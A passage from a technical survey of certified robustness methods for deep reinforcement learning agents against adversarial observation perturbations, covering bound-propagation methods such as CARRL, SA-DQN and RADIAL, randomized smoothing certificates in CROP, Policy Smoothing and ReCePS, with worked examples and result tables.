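*Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) uses these linear bounds to choose actions. Its method, CARRL, leaves the trained Q-network unchanged and takes the action whose Q-value has the highest lower bound. Suppose the network gives left a value of 8 and right a value of 6 at the observation, but the bounds over the box are 2 to 10 for left and 5 to 7 for right. The base policy would go left, but CARRL goes right because right's value is at least 5 throughout the box, while left's could be as low as 2.

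CARRL limits how much value the agent can lose by going right instead of taking the best action. The best action at the true state is worth at most 10, and going right is worth at least 5, so the loss is at most 5. This assumes that the attacker stays inside the box and that the network's Q-values are correct.

CARRL doesn't guarantee that the action stays the same. If the attacker moves the observation, CARRL draws its box around the new one and computes new limits. Left might then be worth at least 5.5, and CARRL would go left. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) reviews CARRL and *CROP* together as certification methods, but the two prove different things. Everett and colleagues make a similar distinction, calling a decision "verified robust" if no allowed perturbation can change it and using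 "certificate" for the limit on how much value the chosen action can lose.

In their CartPole test, an attack that changed each number by up to 0.075 cut the base policy's score from 200 to 105. CARRL, allowing for changes of up to 0.1, restored the score to 200. In a second task, an agent had to avoid another moving agent, and an attacker could alter the other agent's reported position. CARRL reduced collisions, but a box that was too large made the agent overcautious. With a half-width of 2.0, it ran away and never reached its goal.

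These networks are small, with two layers of four units for CartPole and two layers of 64 for collision avoidance. For collision avoidance, Everett and colleagues also tried a slower method with tighter bounds. It led to the same action as Fast-Lin more than 99% of the time for boxes with a half-width below 0.1, so Fast-Lin's looser bounds had little effect there.

CARRL was also tested on Pong, but without propagating bounds through the image network. The attacker could only move the ball down by a few pixels, so the agent computed the Q-values for every possible original position. This gives the exact worst case for that attack, including changes much larger than the certified radii of smoothed Pong agents. For example, if an eight-pixel ball at half contrast moves far enough that it no longer overlaps its old position, the image changes by a Euclidean distance of 2.0. The method doesn't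 cover any other change to the image.

### Training until the bounds separate

If the lower bound on one action's Q-value is above the upper bounds for all the others, the base policy takes that action everywhere in the box. Ordinary Atari networks almost never pass this test because their bounds are too wide. SA-DQN and RADIAL make the bounds part of training. They are two of the methods that Wu and colleagues later smoothed, under the names SA-MDP and RadialRL.

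Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, add a penalty for each state $s$ to the usual Q-learning loss. With $a^*$ as the best action at $s$ and $B(s)$ as the box around it, the penalty is

$$\max\Big\{\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\,\max_{a\ne a^*}\big[Q(\hat s,a)-Q(\hat s,a^*)\big],\; -c\Big\}.$$

The expression in square brackets is another action's lead over $a^*$. If its maximum is negative, no perturbation in the box can change the action. The small constant $c$ stops the penalty from rewarding ever wider margins. One version of SA-DQN replaces the maximum over the box with a provable upper bound, computed with the kind of linear enclosure CARRL uses. The other estimates the maximum with PGD.

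The two versions differ sharply in what one can prove about them. With an attack budget of one brightness level per pixel, the PGD version still won Pong 21 to 0, but the bounds certified none of its actions. The network may well be robust even though these bounds cannot prove it.

Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, train RADIAL with interval bounds, which are cheaper. For Q-networks, the version that worked best penalises overlap between the ranges of different actions. For the chosen action $a$ and another action $y$, the penalty is

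$$D\,\max\Big\{0,\; \overline Q(y)-\underline Q(a)+\frac{D}{2}\Big\}, \qquad D=\max\{0,\,Q(a)-Q(y)\},$$

where $\overline Q$ and $\underline Q$ are the upper and lower limits over the box. Suppose $a$ is worth 8, with limits of 7.2 and 8.8, and $y$ is worth 6, with limits of 5.2 and 6.8. The ranges don't overlap, but they are only 0.4 apart and the penalty asks for 1, so it equals $2\times0.6=1.2$. The factor $D$ makes near-ties count for little, since confusing two equally good actions does no harm.

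Oikarinen and colleagues measured how often the bounds prove that changing each pixel by up to one level can't alter the action. They also attacked both agents with PGD, which could change each pixel by up to five levels.

| Game | Actions certified, SA-DQN | Actions certified, RADIAL | Score under attack, SA-DQN | Score under attack, RADIAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Heist | 97.6% | 98.1% | 1,130 | 1,183 |
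| Freeway | 100.0% | 99.8% | 27.7 | 29.1 |
| Pong | 100.0% | 89.4% | −19.8 | 21.0 |
| RoadRunner | 60.2% | 99.4% | 3,350 | 23,820 |

In Pong, the share of actions certified at a small perturbation budget was a poor guide to performance at a larger one. SA-DQN's actions were all certified at a budget of one level, but it lost nearly every point at five levels, while RADIAL, with fewer certified actions, won every point.

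The high certification rates came with little loss of score on clean frames. RADIAL scored 33.2 on Freeway, compared with 33.9 for an ordinary agent, and slightly beat the ordinary agent on Bank Heist and RoadRunner. SA-DQN scored 30.0 on Freeway.

Oikarinen and colleagues avoid the common name "certified defense" for this kind of training because it can't provide certificates for data the network hasn't seen. A high certification rate in test games doesn't guarantee that the next state will be certified, but the agent can compute the bounds at that state before it acts to check whether the certificate holds.

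### Comparison with smoothing

| | Product of layer norms | Interval and linear bounds | Smoothing in *CROP* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy covered | Base policy | Base policy | Smoothed policy |
| Perturbations covered | Euclidean ball or box, depending on the matrix norm | Usually a box | Euclidean ball |
| Network size | Any, but very loose for deep networks not built for it | Atari networks, if trained for it | Any |
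| Cost per decision | One pass through the network | A few passes | 10,000 passes |
| Certainty | No sampling error | No sampling error | Each sampled bound may fail with a small probability |

Certifying the base policy usually requires the developer to replace the original network with one trained for tight bounds, just as a smoothed agent needs a denoiser or training on noisy frames to play well. This reduces the advantage of covering the base policy, but SA-DQN and RADIAL agents still play well without any noise, whereas smoothing them without retraining can ruin their scores.

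The two kinds of certificate are hard to compare because they use different norms. At the noise levels that suit Pong, smoothing can't certify a change of one level in every pixel, while the bounds certify it at every step for SA-DQN. But at those noise levels a smoothed radius can reach 0.067, enough for a change of 17 levels in a single pixel. SA-DQN's box allows a change of only one level per pixel, and the largest Euclidean ball that fits inside it has a radius of 0.0039. Linear bounds can also be computed over a Euclidean ball, and CARRL's formula allows this, but the certification rates above are for boxes.

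The deterministic methods are much faster than smoothing. Brau and colleagues report that a Lipschitz-bounded network needs only one forward pass per certificate. CARRL took 0.68 milliseconds per decision on CartPole and 1.85 on collision avoidance, compared with 0.24 and 0.30 for the plain network. Wu and colleagues needed seconds for the 10,000 passes they used in smoothing. A box test gives only a yes or no for one budget, so finding the largest budget that passes takes several tests, but even 20 of them would take far less time than smoothing.

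The deterministic certificates have no sampling error, but rounding can invalidate them too.

Smoothing has an advantage on large networks because it can certify a network of any size, including one whose weights the developer can't inspect. Oikarinen and colleagues also trained PPO agents with interval bounds on a much larger network, for the ProcGen games. In FruitBot, an attack of five levels per pixel cut the ordinary agent's score on the game levels it trained on from 30.2 to 8.8, but cut the RADIAL agent's score only from 28.0 to 27.5. However, these are results under attack, and the paper reports no certification rates for that network.

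## What does a per-step radius imply for a whole episode?

A certified radius protects a single action, but a developer usually cares about the score at the end of the episode. In a deterministic environment, the radii can guarantee that score. Suppose the smoothed policy plays an episode without an attacker, and we record the certified radius at every step. If the attacker's budget $\varepsilon$ is below the smallest of these radii, the attacker can't change the first action, so the agent reaches the same second state. The radius at that state protects the second action, and so on until the episode ends with the same score.

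In an environment with random events, the next episode may pass through states for which nobody has computed a radius. The agent can compute a radius at each step as it plays. If every radius exceeds the attacker's budget, the attacker changed no action, and the same random events would have led to the same episode without an attack. But this guarantee is available only after the episode ends.

### One fragile step

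Suppose 499 of the 500 radii in a recorded episode are at least 0.05 and one is 0.001. An attacker with a budget of 0.002 may be able to change the action at that one step. The agent then enters a state that the recorded episode never reached, and the radii recorded for later steps don't apply there. The attacker may gain nothing from the change, but we can't rule out from these radii that the agent loses the whole game.

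Steps with a small radius are common. In Pong, the radius is small while the ball flies away from the agent, so the smallest radius in an episode usually comes from a moment when the action hardly matters. CROP-LoAct also certifies nothing at a step where the two best actions are nearly tied, and one such step leaves the whole episode without a guarantee.

### Following the attacker into new states

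Wu and colleagues handle fragile steps with their tree search, CROP-LoRe, which follows the attacker into these new states. The search needs to know which actions an attacker with a given budget could cause at each state. Their Theorem 4 answers this by comparing the best action with every other action, and not only with the runner-up. If $p_1 \ge p_2 \ge p_3 \ge \dots$ are the normalised values in order, then

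$$r^k = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_{k+1})\Big)$$

is a radius within which the agent takes one of its top $k$ actions. For $k=1$ this is the ordinary certified radius, and the proof is the same with $a_{k+1}$ in place of the runner-up. With values of 0.70, 0.55 and 0.40 and $\sigma = 0.1$, the radii are 0.020 and 0.039. An attacker with a budget of 0.03 might cause the second action but can't cause the third.

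An invented two-move game shows how the search works. At the start, the agent prefers left, with a radius of 0.02. Moving left takes it to a state with a radius of 0.05, where its preferred action scores 10 and the other scores 4. Moving right takes it to a state with a radius of 0.03, where its preferred action scores 7 and the other scores 0.

| Budget | Scores the attacker might cause | Guaranteed score |
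|---|---|---|
| Below 0.02 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.02 to 0.03 | 10, 7 | 7 |
| 0.03 to 0.05 | 10, 7, 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 or more | 10, 7, 4, 0 | 0 |

The guarantee falls to zero at 0.03, the radius of a state that the agent never visits in an unattacked game, so examining only the original episode would not reveal this value.

CROP-LoRe builds such a table automatically:

1. It plays the episode with a budget of zero. At each state, it puts every action that the attacker can't yet cause into a priority queue, a list that always returns its smallest entry first. The entries are ordered by the budget each action requires.
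2. It takes the first entry from the queue and raises the budget to that value.
3. It returns to the state in question, takes the new action, and plays on to the end, following every action that the current budget allows. Actions that are still out of reach join the queue.
4. It records the lowest score found so far. This is the guaranteed score for every budget up to the next entry in the queue.

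The guarantee can change only at the budgets in the queue, so the search doesn't have to test any others.

When the samples aren't enough to tell the best action from another one, CROP-LoRe sets the radius to zero and follows both actions, so it branches at near-ties even when the attacker's budget is zero. At that budget, the pseudocode can return a bound below the score without an attack, because it also allows for wrong choices due to sampling. Wu and colleagues write that the two are equal.

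The search has to return to earlier states and try different actions, so the developer needs a simulator that can restore a saved state. The developer doesn't need a formula for how the environment works. The result applies only to the starting state of the search, so every other starting state needs a separate search.

### The cost of the search

If the attacker can cause either of two actions at every step, the number of possible episodes doubles with each step. Ten steps of CartPole then require decisions at up to 1,023 states. Highway has five actions, so ten steps can require decisions at 2.4 million states. At 2 seconds per decision, the fastest time that Wu and colleagues report for 10,000 draws, the Highway search would take eight weeks.

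Two shortcuts reduce the work. The program stores the results for each state it searches, so it can reuse them if another sequence of actions leads to the same state. In games without negative rewards, it also stops an episode as soon as the score reaches the lowest final score found so far, because playing on can't lower the guarantee. Wu and colleagues say they removed the penalty for losing a ball in Freeway to allow this, but Freeway has no ball, so they presumably mean Pong.

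Even so, the search time still grows exponentially with the number of steps in the worst case. Wu and colleagues searched 200 steps in the Atari games but only 10 in CartPole and Highway, where unattacked episodes last up to 200 and 30 steps, respectively. Some searches finished in a few hours and others took four to five days. At 2 seconds per decision, a search can cover 216,000 states in five days, and a tree that splits in two at every step exceeds that number at the 18th step. A 200-step search can therefore finish in that time only if most steps have radii above the budget or the shortcuts remove nearly all the branches.

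### What the search certified

On Freeway, RadialRL had the highest guaranteed scores, followed by SA-MDP (CVX) and SA-MDP (PGD). With a budget of 1.2, CROP-LoRe guaranteed RadialRL 2 points at $\sigma = 0.75$ and 1 point at $\sigma = 1.0$. With a budget of 1.5, it guaranteed 1 point at $\sigma = 1.5$ and none at $\sigma = 4.0$.

Two points in 200 steps is close to what a good agent earns, since an agent that scores 32.6 points in 2,500 steps would collect about 2.6 in 200 at a steady rate. But the scores of smoothed Freeway agents suggest that some move up regardless of the traffic. The search tree for such an agent has a single branch, so a high guarantee is easy to get and doesn't show that the agent can respond to cars when it is under attack.

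On Pong, CROP-LoRe guaranteed more than zero points only for small $\sigma$ and a narrow range of small budgets. Pong has many steps with nearly equal Q-values, which would make the tree branch early and often.

Wu and colleagues also attacked the agents with PGD and found that the score under attack often equalled the guaranteed score. The worst-case score lies between these two, so when they are equal, the worst case is known exactly. The match is less impressive for budgets below the smallest radius, where both scores must equal the unattacked score. In Highway, a clear gap remained for RadialRL and CARRL at high noise, which could mean that the attack was too weak or the guarantee too loose.

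### Noise over the whole episode

CROP-GRe, the other method for whole episodes in *CROP*, avoids the tree. It treats all the perturbations in an episode as one long vector and the final score as a function of that vector. If the attacker can use a budget of $\varepsilon$ at each of $H$ steps, the long vector has a length of at most

$$\sqrt{\varepsilon^2 + \varepsilon^2 + \dots + \varepsilon^2} = \varepsilon\sqrt{H}.$$

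The method runs 10,000 episodes with Gaussian noise added to every observation and uses their scores to bound the effect of any perturbation vector with this norm.

In these episodes, the agent acts on a single noisy copy of each observation instead of using the smoothed policy. If left has the higher Q-value on 60% of the draws, this agent goes left 60% of the time, while a smoothed policy based on votes always goes left. The single-draw agent needs one pass through the network per decision instead of 10,000, but its certificate doesn't apply to the smoothed policy.

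The first bound in CROP-GRe concerns the expected score. If scores lie between $J_{\min}$ and $J_{\max}$, the attack lowers the expected score by at most

$$\frac{J_{\max}-J_{\min}}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\varepsilon\sqrt{H}.$$

This is the Lipschitz argument for smoothed Q-values, applied to scores. For CartPole with 200 steps, scores from 0 to 200, $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.005$, the bound allows the expected score to fall by up to 113 points. An average of 195 in the noisy games therefore guarantees an expected score of about 80 under attack, after subtracting 2.4 points for sampling error. The halved Lipschitz constant would raise the guarantee to 136, and the normal CDF bound for averages would raise it to 172. Much of the looseness comes from the formula Wu and colleagues chose for their expectation bound, which they call too loose for practical use.

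### The percentile bound

Their preferred alternative bounds a percentile of the score, usually the median. For any score $y$, the probability of scoring at most $y$ is the average of a function that is 1 in some noisy games and 0 in the others. The inverse normal CDF therefore limits how fast this probability can change, as it does for Q-values. To bound the $p$-th percentile under attack, one looks up a lower percentile in the games without an attack:

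$$p' = \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{H}}{\sigma}\right).$$

In the CartPole example, $\varepsilon\sqrt{H}/\sigma = 0.005 \times 14.14 / 0.1 = 0.707$. For the median, $\Phi^{-1}(0.5) = 0$, so $p' = \Phi(-0.707) = 0.24$. The median score under attack is at least the 24th percentile of the scores without an attack.

Sampling error lowers the bound slightly further. When the 10,000 scores are sorted from lowest to highest, the 24th percentile is near position 2,398. But the samples could be unusually good, so the method uses the score at about position 2,327 to reach 95% confidence. If that score is 150, the agent's median score is at least 150 under any attack the theorem covers. The bound is always a score from one of the noisy games, and it doesn't depend on the highest and lowest possible scores.

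The next table uses $\sigma = 0.1$. Its two middle columns are for $\varepsilon = 0.005$, and the last column shows the largest per-step budget for which 10,000 games can give any bound on the median.

| Steps | Loss in expected score (share of range) | Percentile that bounds the median | Largest budget per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 44th | 0.109 |
| 50 | 28% | 36th | 0.049 |
| 200 | 56% | 24th | 0.024 |
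| 500 | 89% | 13th | 0.015 |
| 2,500 | over 100% | 0.6th | 0.007 |

At the largest perturbation budget the method can certify, its lower bound on the score is the lowest score in 10,000 games. At larger budgets, even that score is too high to be a valid lower bound, so the method returns none.

Whether the percentile bound beats the smallest-radius argument depends on the episode. If every radius in a 500-step episode is at least 0.02, the smallest-radius argument guarantees the entire score for budgets below 0.02. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the percentile bound guarantees only the 13th-percentile score at a budget of 0.005 and nothing at budgets above 0.015. If one radius is zero, the smallest-radius argument guarantees nothing at any budget, but the percentile bound is unaffected because it doesn't require individual actions to stay the same.

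### An attacker who watches the agent

Wu and colleagues concede that CROP-GRe doesn't cover an adaptive attacker, who chooses each perturbation after seeing how the episode has gone so far. Their proof treats the perturbations as a fixed vector and averages over the noise. An adaptive attacker's perturbations can depend on that noise, because noise in the first observation affects the first action, and the action affects the next state, which the attacker can use to choose the next perturbation. The proof requires the noisy observations, across many episodes, to follow the original Gaussian distribution shifted by a constant, and with an adaptive attacker they no longer do.

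This exception includes ordinary PGD attacks, which compute each perturbation from the current frame, because that frame depends on earlier actions and so on earlier noise. The attack that Wu and colleagues use to test their bound is also adaptive in this sense. CROP-LoRe doesn't have this problem, because its tree includes every action that any perturbation within the budget could cause.

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, prove a bound that does hold against adaptive attackers. Their agent is the single-draw agent. Their attacker has a budget $B$ for the whole episode, so that

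$$\sqrt{\|\delta_1\|_2^2 + \|\delta_2\|_2^2 + \dots} \le B,$$

and may save it for the moments that matter, such as when the ball approaches the paddle in Pong. If the agent reaches a given score with probability at least $p$ when there is no attack, then under any such attack it still reaches that score with probability at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{B}{\sigma}\right).$$

For $p = 0.95$, $\sigma = 0.1$ and $B = 0.05$, the bound is 0.87. It is the same whether the attacker uses the whole budget $B$ on one frame or decides how to use it as the episode unfolds.

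The proof builds on the Neyman–Pearson lemma. For a fixed shift of the noise, this lemma identifies the worst set of outcomes among all those with probability $p$. Kumar and colleagues extend it to adaptive attackers in three steps:

1. An attacker who makes random choices is no stronger than one who doesn't. Some sequence of random choices does the most damage, and the attacker could always use that sequence.
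2. Using up the remaining budget at the last step never makes the worst case better for the agent. One can therefore assume that the attacker spends all of $B$.
3. Once the earlier history is fixed, only the length of the remaining perturbation matters, because Gaussian noise has the same spread in every direction. Two successive perturbations of lengths $a$ and $b$ can therefore be merged into a single earlier one of length $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$ without changing the worst-case probability. Working backwards from the end, the proof moves the whole budget into the first number of the first observation.

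After the last step, the attack is a fixed shift of length $B$, and the formula for ordinary smoothing applies. Kumar and colleagues also show that the bound can't be improved without further assumptions. In their worst-case game, the agent makes one decision, based only on whether the first number of the noisy observation is below a threshold. A shift of length $B$ lowers the probability of success exactly to the bound.

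The theorem also implies that CROP-GRe's published bound on the median holds against adaptive attackers, which the original proof doesn't establish. An attacker with a budget of $\varepsilon$ at every step has a total budget of at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{H}$, and substituting this total for $B$ gives the percentile formula in *CROP*. The expectation bound also follows, with the halved constant. Kumar and colleagues don't assume that the next state depends only on the current one, so their theorem also covers games with hidden information and agents with memory.

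### From probabilities to an expected score

For a game that the agent either wins or loses, the bound on the probability of winning is also a bound on the expected score. For other games, Kumar and colleagues apply the theorem to every possible score and add up the results.

Suppose an agent scores at least 1 point in 95% of 10,000 noisy games and 2 points, the maximum, in 80%, for an average of 1.75. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bounds the sampling error at all scores at once. Allowing for that error lowers both shares by 1.4 percentage points, to 93.6% and 78.6%. With $B/\sigma = 0.5$, the theorem reduces them to 84.7% and 61.6%. The expected score under attack is then at least $0.847 + 0.616 = 1.46$.

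Solving this kind of bound for the budget gives the whole-episode radius that CAMP tries to enlarge during training.

### Results in four games

Kumar and colleagues trained their agents with noise and tested them on CartPole, Freeway, Mountain Car and a one-point version of Pong that lasts about 100 steps. In Mountain Car, the agent has 999 steps to drive a car up a hill and chooses a continuous acceleration at each step. A per-step radius can't certify that a continuous action stays unchanged, but a bound on the final result works without modification.

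The agents use several recent frames at each decision. The attacker may alter each frame only once, when it arrives, and the altered frame and its noise then stay unchanged in the agent's memory. Reusing noise would undermine a per-step certificate, but the adaptive theorem covers an attacker who knows all past noise.

In Pong and CartPole, the guaranteed average score of the noisy agent was higher than the score an undefended agent achieved under an actual attack. The attack used its budget only on frames where choosing the wrong action would lose a lot of estimated value. The comparison favours the undefended agent, because its score comes from a single attack while the noisy agent's guarantee covers the worst case.

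The noisy agents performed much better under an attack adapted to the noise than their certificates guaranteed. Kumar and colleagues leave open whether the certificates are loose for these games or the attack was weak.

They also report, after trying full games of Pong, that the certificates don't scale with the length of the game. The formula suggests why. Suppose an agent wins a single round 98% of the time without an attack. With $B = \sigma$, it is guaranteed to win at least 85% of the time under attack, so the attack lowers its average score by at most 0.13 points per round. Now suppose an agent wins a full game 21 to 0 98% of the time. The same budget again lowers the guaranteed probability to 85%, but the bound must allow for the agent losing the other games 0 to 21. That lowers the guaranteed average by more than five points, even though the attacker may only have had enough budget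 to disrupt one round. The certificate uses only the distribution of final scores, which doesn't show that a lost round leaves the next one unaffected.

### Bounds from the distance between distributions

*ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) searches for the worst distribution of episodes instead of the worst attack. Every attack changes how likely each possible episode is. Gaussian noise limits how much an attack with a given budget can change this distribution, as measured by an f-divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The method finds the lowest expected score among all distributions within that limit. Some of these distributions may not correspond to any real attack, but including them can only lower the result, so it remains a valid lower bound.

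Searching over distributions of whole episodes looks hopeless, but the problem is convex and has an equivalent form with only two unknown numbers. If $J$ is the score, $f$ the function that defines the divergence, $f^*$ its convex conjugate and $\varepsilon'$ the limit on the divergence, the lowest expected score is

$$\max_{\xi>0,\;\eta}\; \xi\Big(\eta - \mathbb{E}\big[f^*(\eta + \varepsilon' - J/\xi)\big]\Big).$$

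The expectation is over games without an attack, so the developer can estimate it by playing such games. Any choice of $\xi$ and $\eta$ gives a valid lower bound, but some choices give higher bounds than others. The method can therefore use a small set of games to find good values, then compute the bound from a larger, separate set.

One possible divergence is total variation, the share of probability that two distributions don't have in common. For $B = 0.05$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, it is at most 20%. If the average CartPole score without an attack is 195 out of 200, this guarantees only 155 under attack, while the normal CDF bound guarantees 186. For Euclidean attacks, the method uses the hockey-stick divergence, which compares the probability of an event under attack with $\theta$ times its probability without an attack. With suitable values of $\theta$, its guarantee is as strong as that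 of the CDF bound.

Mu and colleagues report higher certified average scores and better efficiency than earlier methods. They also cover several other norms and attackers who alter the agent's actions instead of its observations. For Euclidean attacks on observations, *Policy Smoothing* leaves little room for improvement. Its worst-case game can reproduce any distribution of scores, so no method that relies only on this distribution can guarantee a higher average. Any improvement for these attacks would have to come from smaller allowances for sampling error.

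### Guarantees for a cautious developer

An average can hide occasional disasters. Li and colleagues therefore extend the method to the exponential utility of the score,

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta J}\big], \qquad \beta < 0,$$

which is roughly the average minus a penalty for variance. An agent that always scores 10 has a utility of 10. One that scores 0 or 20 with equal probability has the same average, but with $\beta = -0.2$ its utility is only 3.4.

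Their derivation assumes that the attacker perturbs only the first observation, on the grounds that this affects everything that follows. This would be a serious restriction in general, but for Euclidean attacks and Gaussian noise, the proof by Kumar and colleagues shows that an attacker who can act at every step can do no more damage in the worst case. Kumar and colleagues' bounds on the probability of each score would also bound the exponential utility directly, since the utility rises whenever higher scores become more likely.

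Li and colleagues trained agents with different degrees of risk aversion on Lunar Lander (a spacecraft-landing game), CartPole and a simulation of a machine that wears out, then compared their certified bounds using noise levels of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.5. Risk-averse training generally gave higher bounds than ordinary training, even for the plain average, and the advantage was greatest at large budgets. In Lunar Lander, the bounds rose as the training parameter went from $-0.3$ to $-0.7$ and fell at $-0.8$, where the agent had become too cautious.

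The budgets for Lunar Lander go up to 1, which is 20 times the noise level. At seven times the noise level, an outcome with a 99.97% probability without an attack has a guaranteed probability of only 0.02% under attack. For most of the range, the certificate therefore can't guarantee much more than the worst possible score, and differences between agents there are hard to interpret as differences in robustness.

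The Euclidean bounds may also contain an error. The printed limit on the hockey-stick divergence contains the term $\log(\theta)/(2\varepsilon)$, but a direct calculation gives $\sigma\log(\theta)/\varepsilon$. The two terms agree only when $\sigma = 0.5$, the noise level used for the machine. For any other $\sigma$, the printed limit is too small unless $\theta = 1$, so it excludes some possible attacks. If the code uses the printed formula, the bounds for Lunar Lander and CartPole could be too high.

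In the machine task, wear runs from 0 to 10. A repair costs 2, but waiting until wear reaches 9 forces a repair that costs 5. The best policy repairs the machine once wear passes a threshold, and risk-averse training lowers that threshold. This caution may help against perturbations because it makes mistakes less expensive. If the agent normally repairs at 6, an attacker who makes 6.5 look like 5.5 delays the repair while wear is still some way below 9. Li and colleagues argue instead that the cautious agent is more likely to make the same decision when it sees a perturbed state. That seems less likely, because lowering the threshold only moves the fragile states, and an observation just above the new threshold is as easy to push across it as before.
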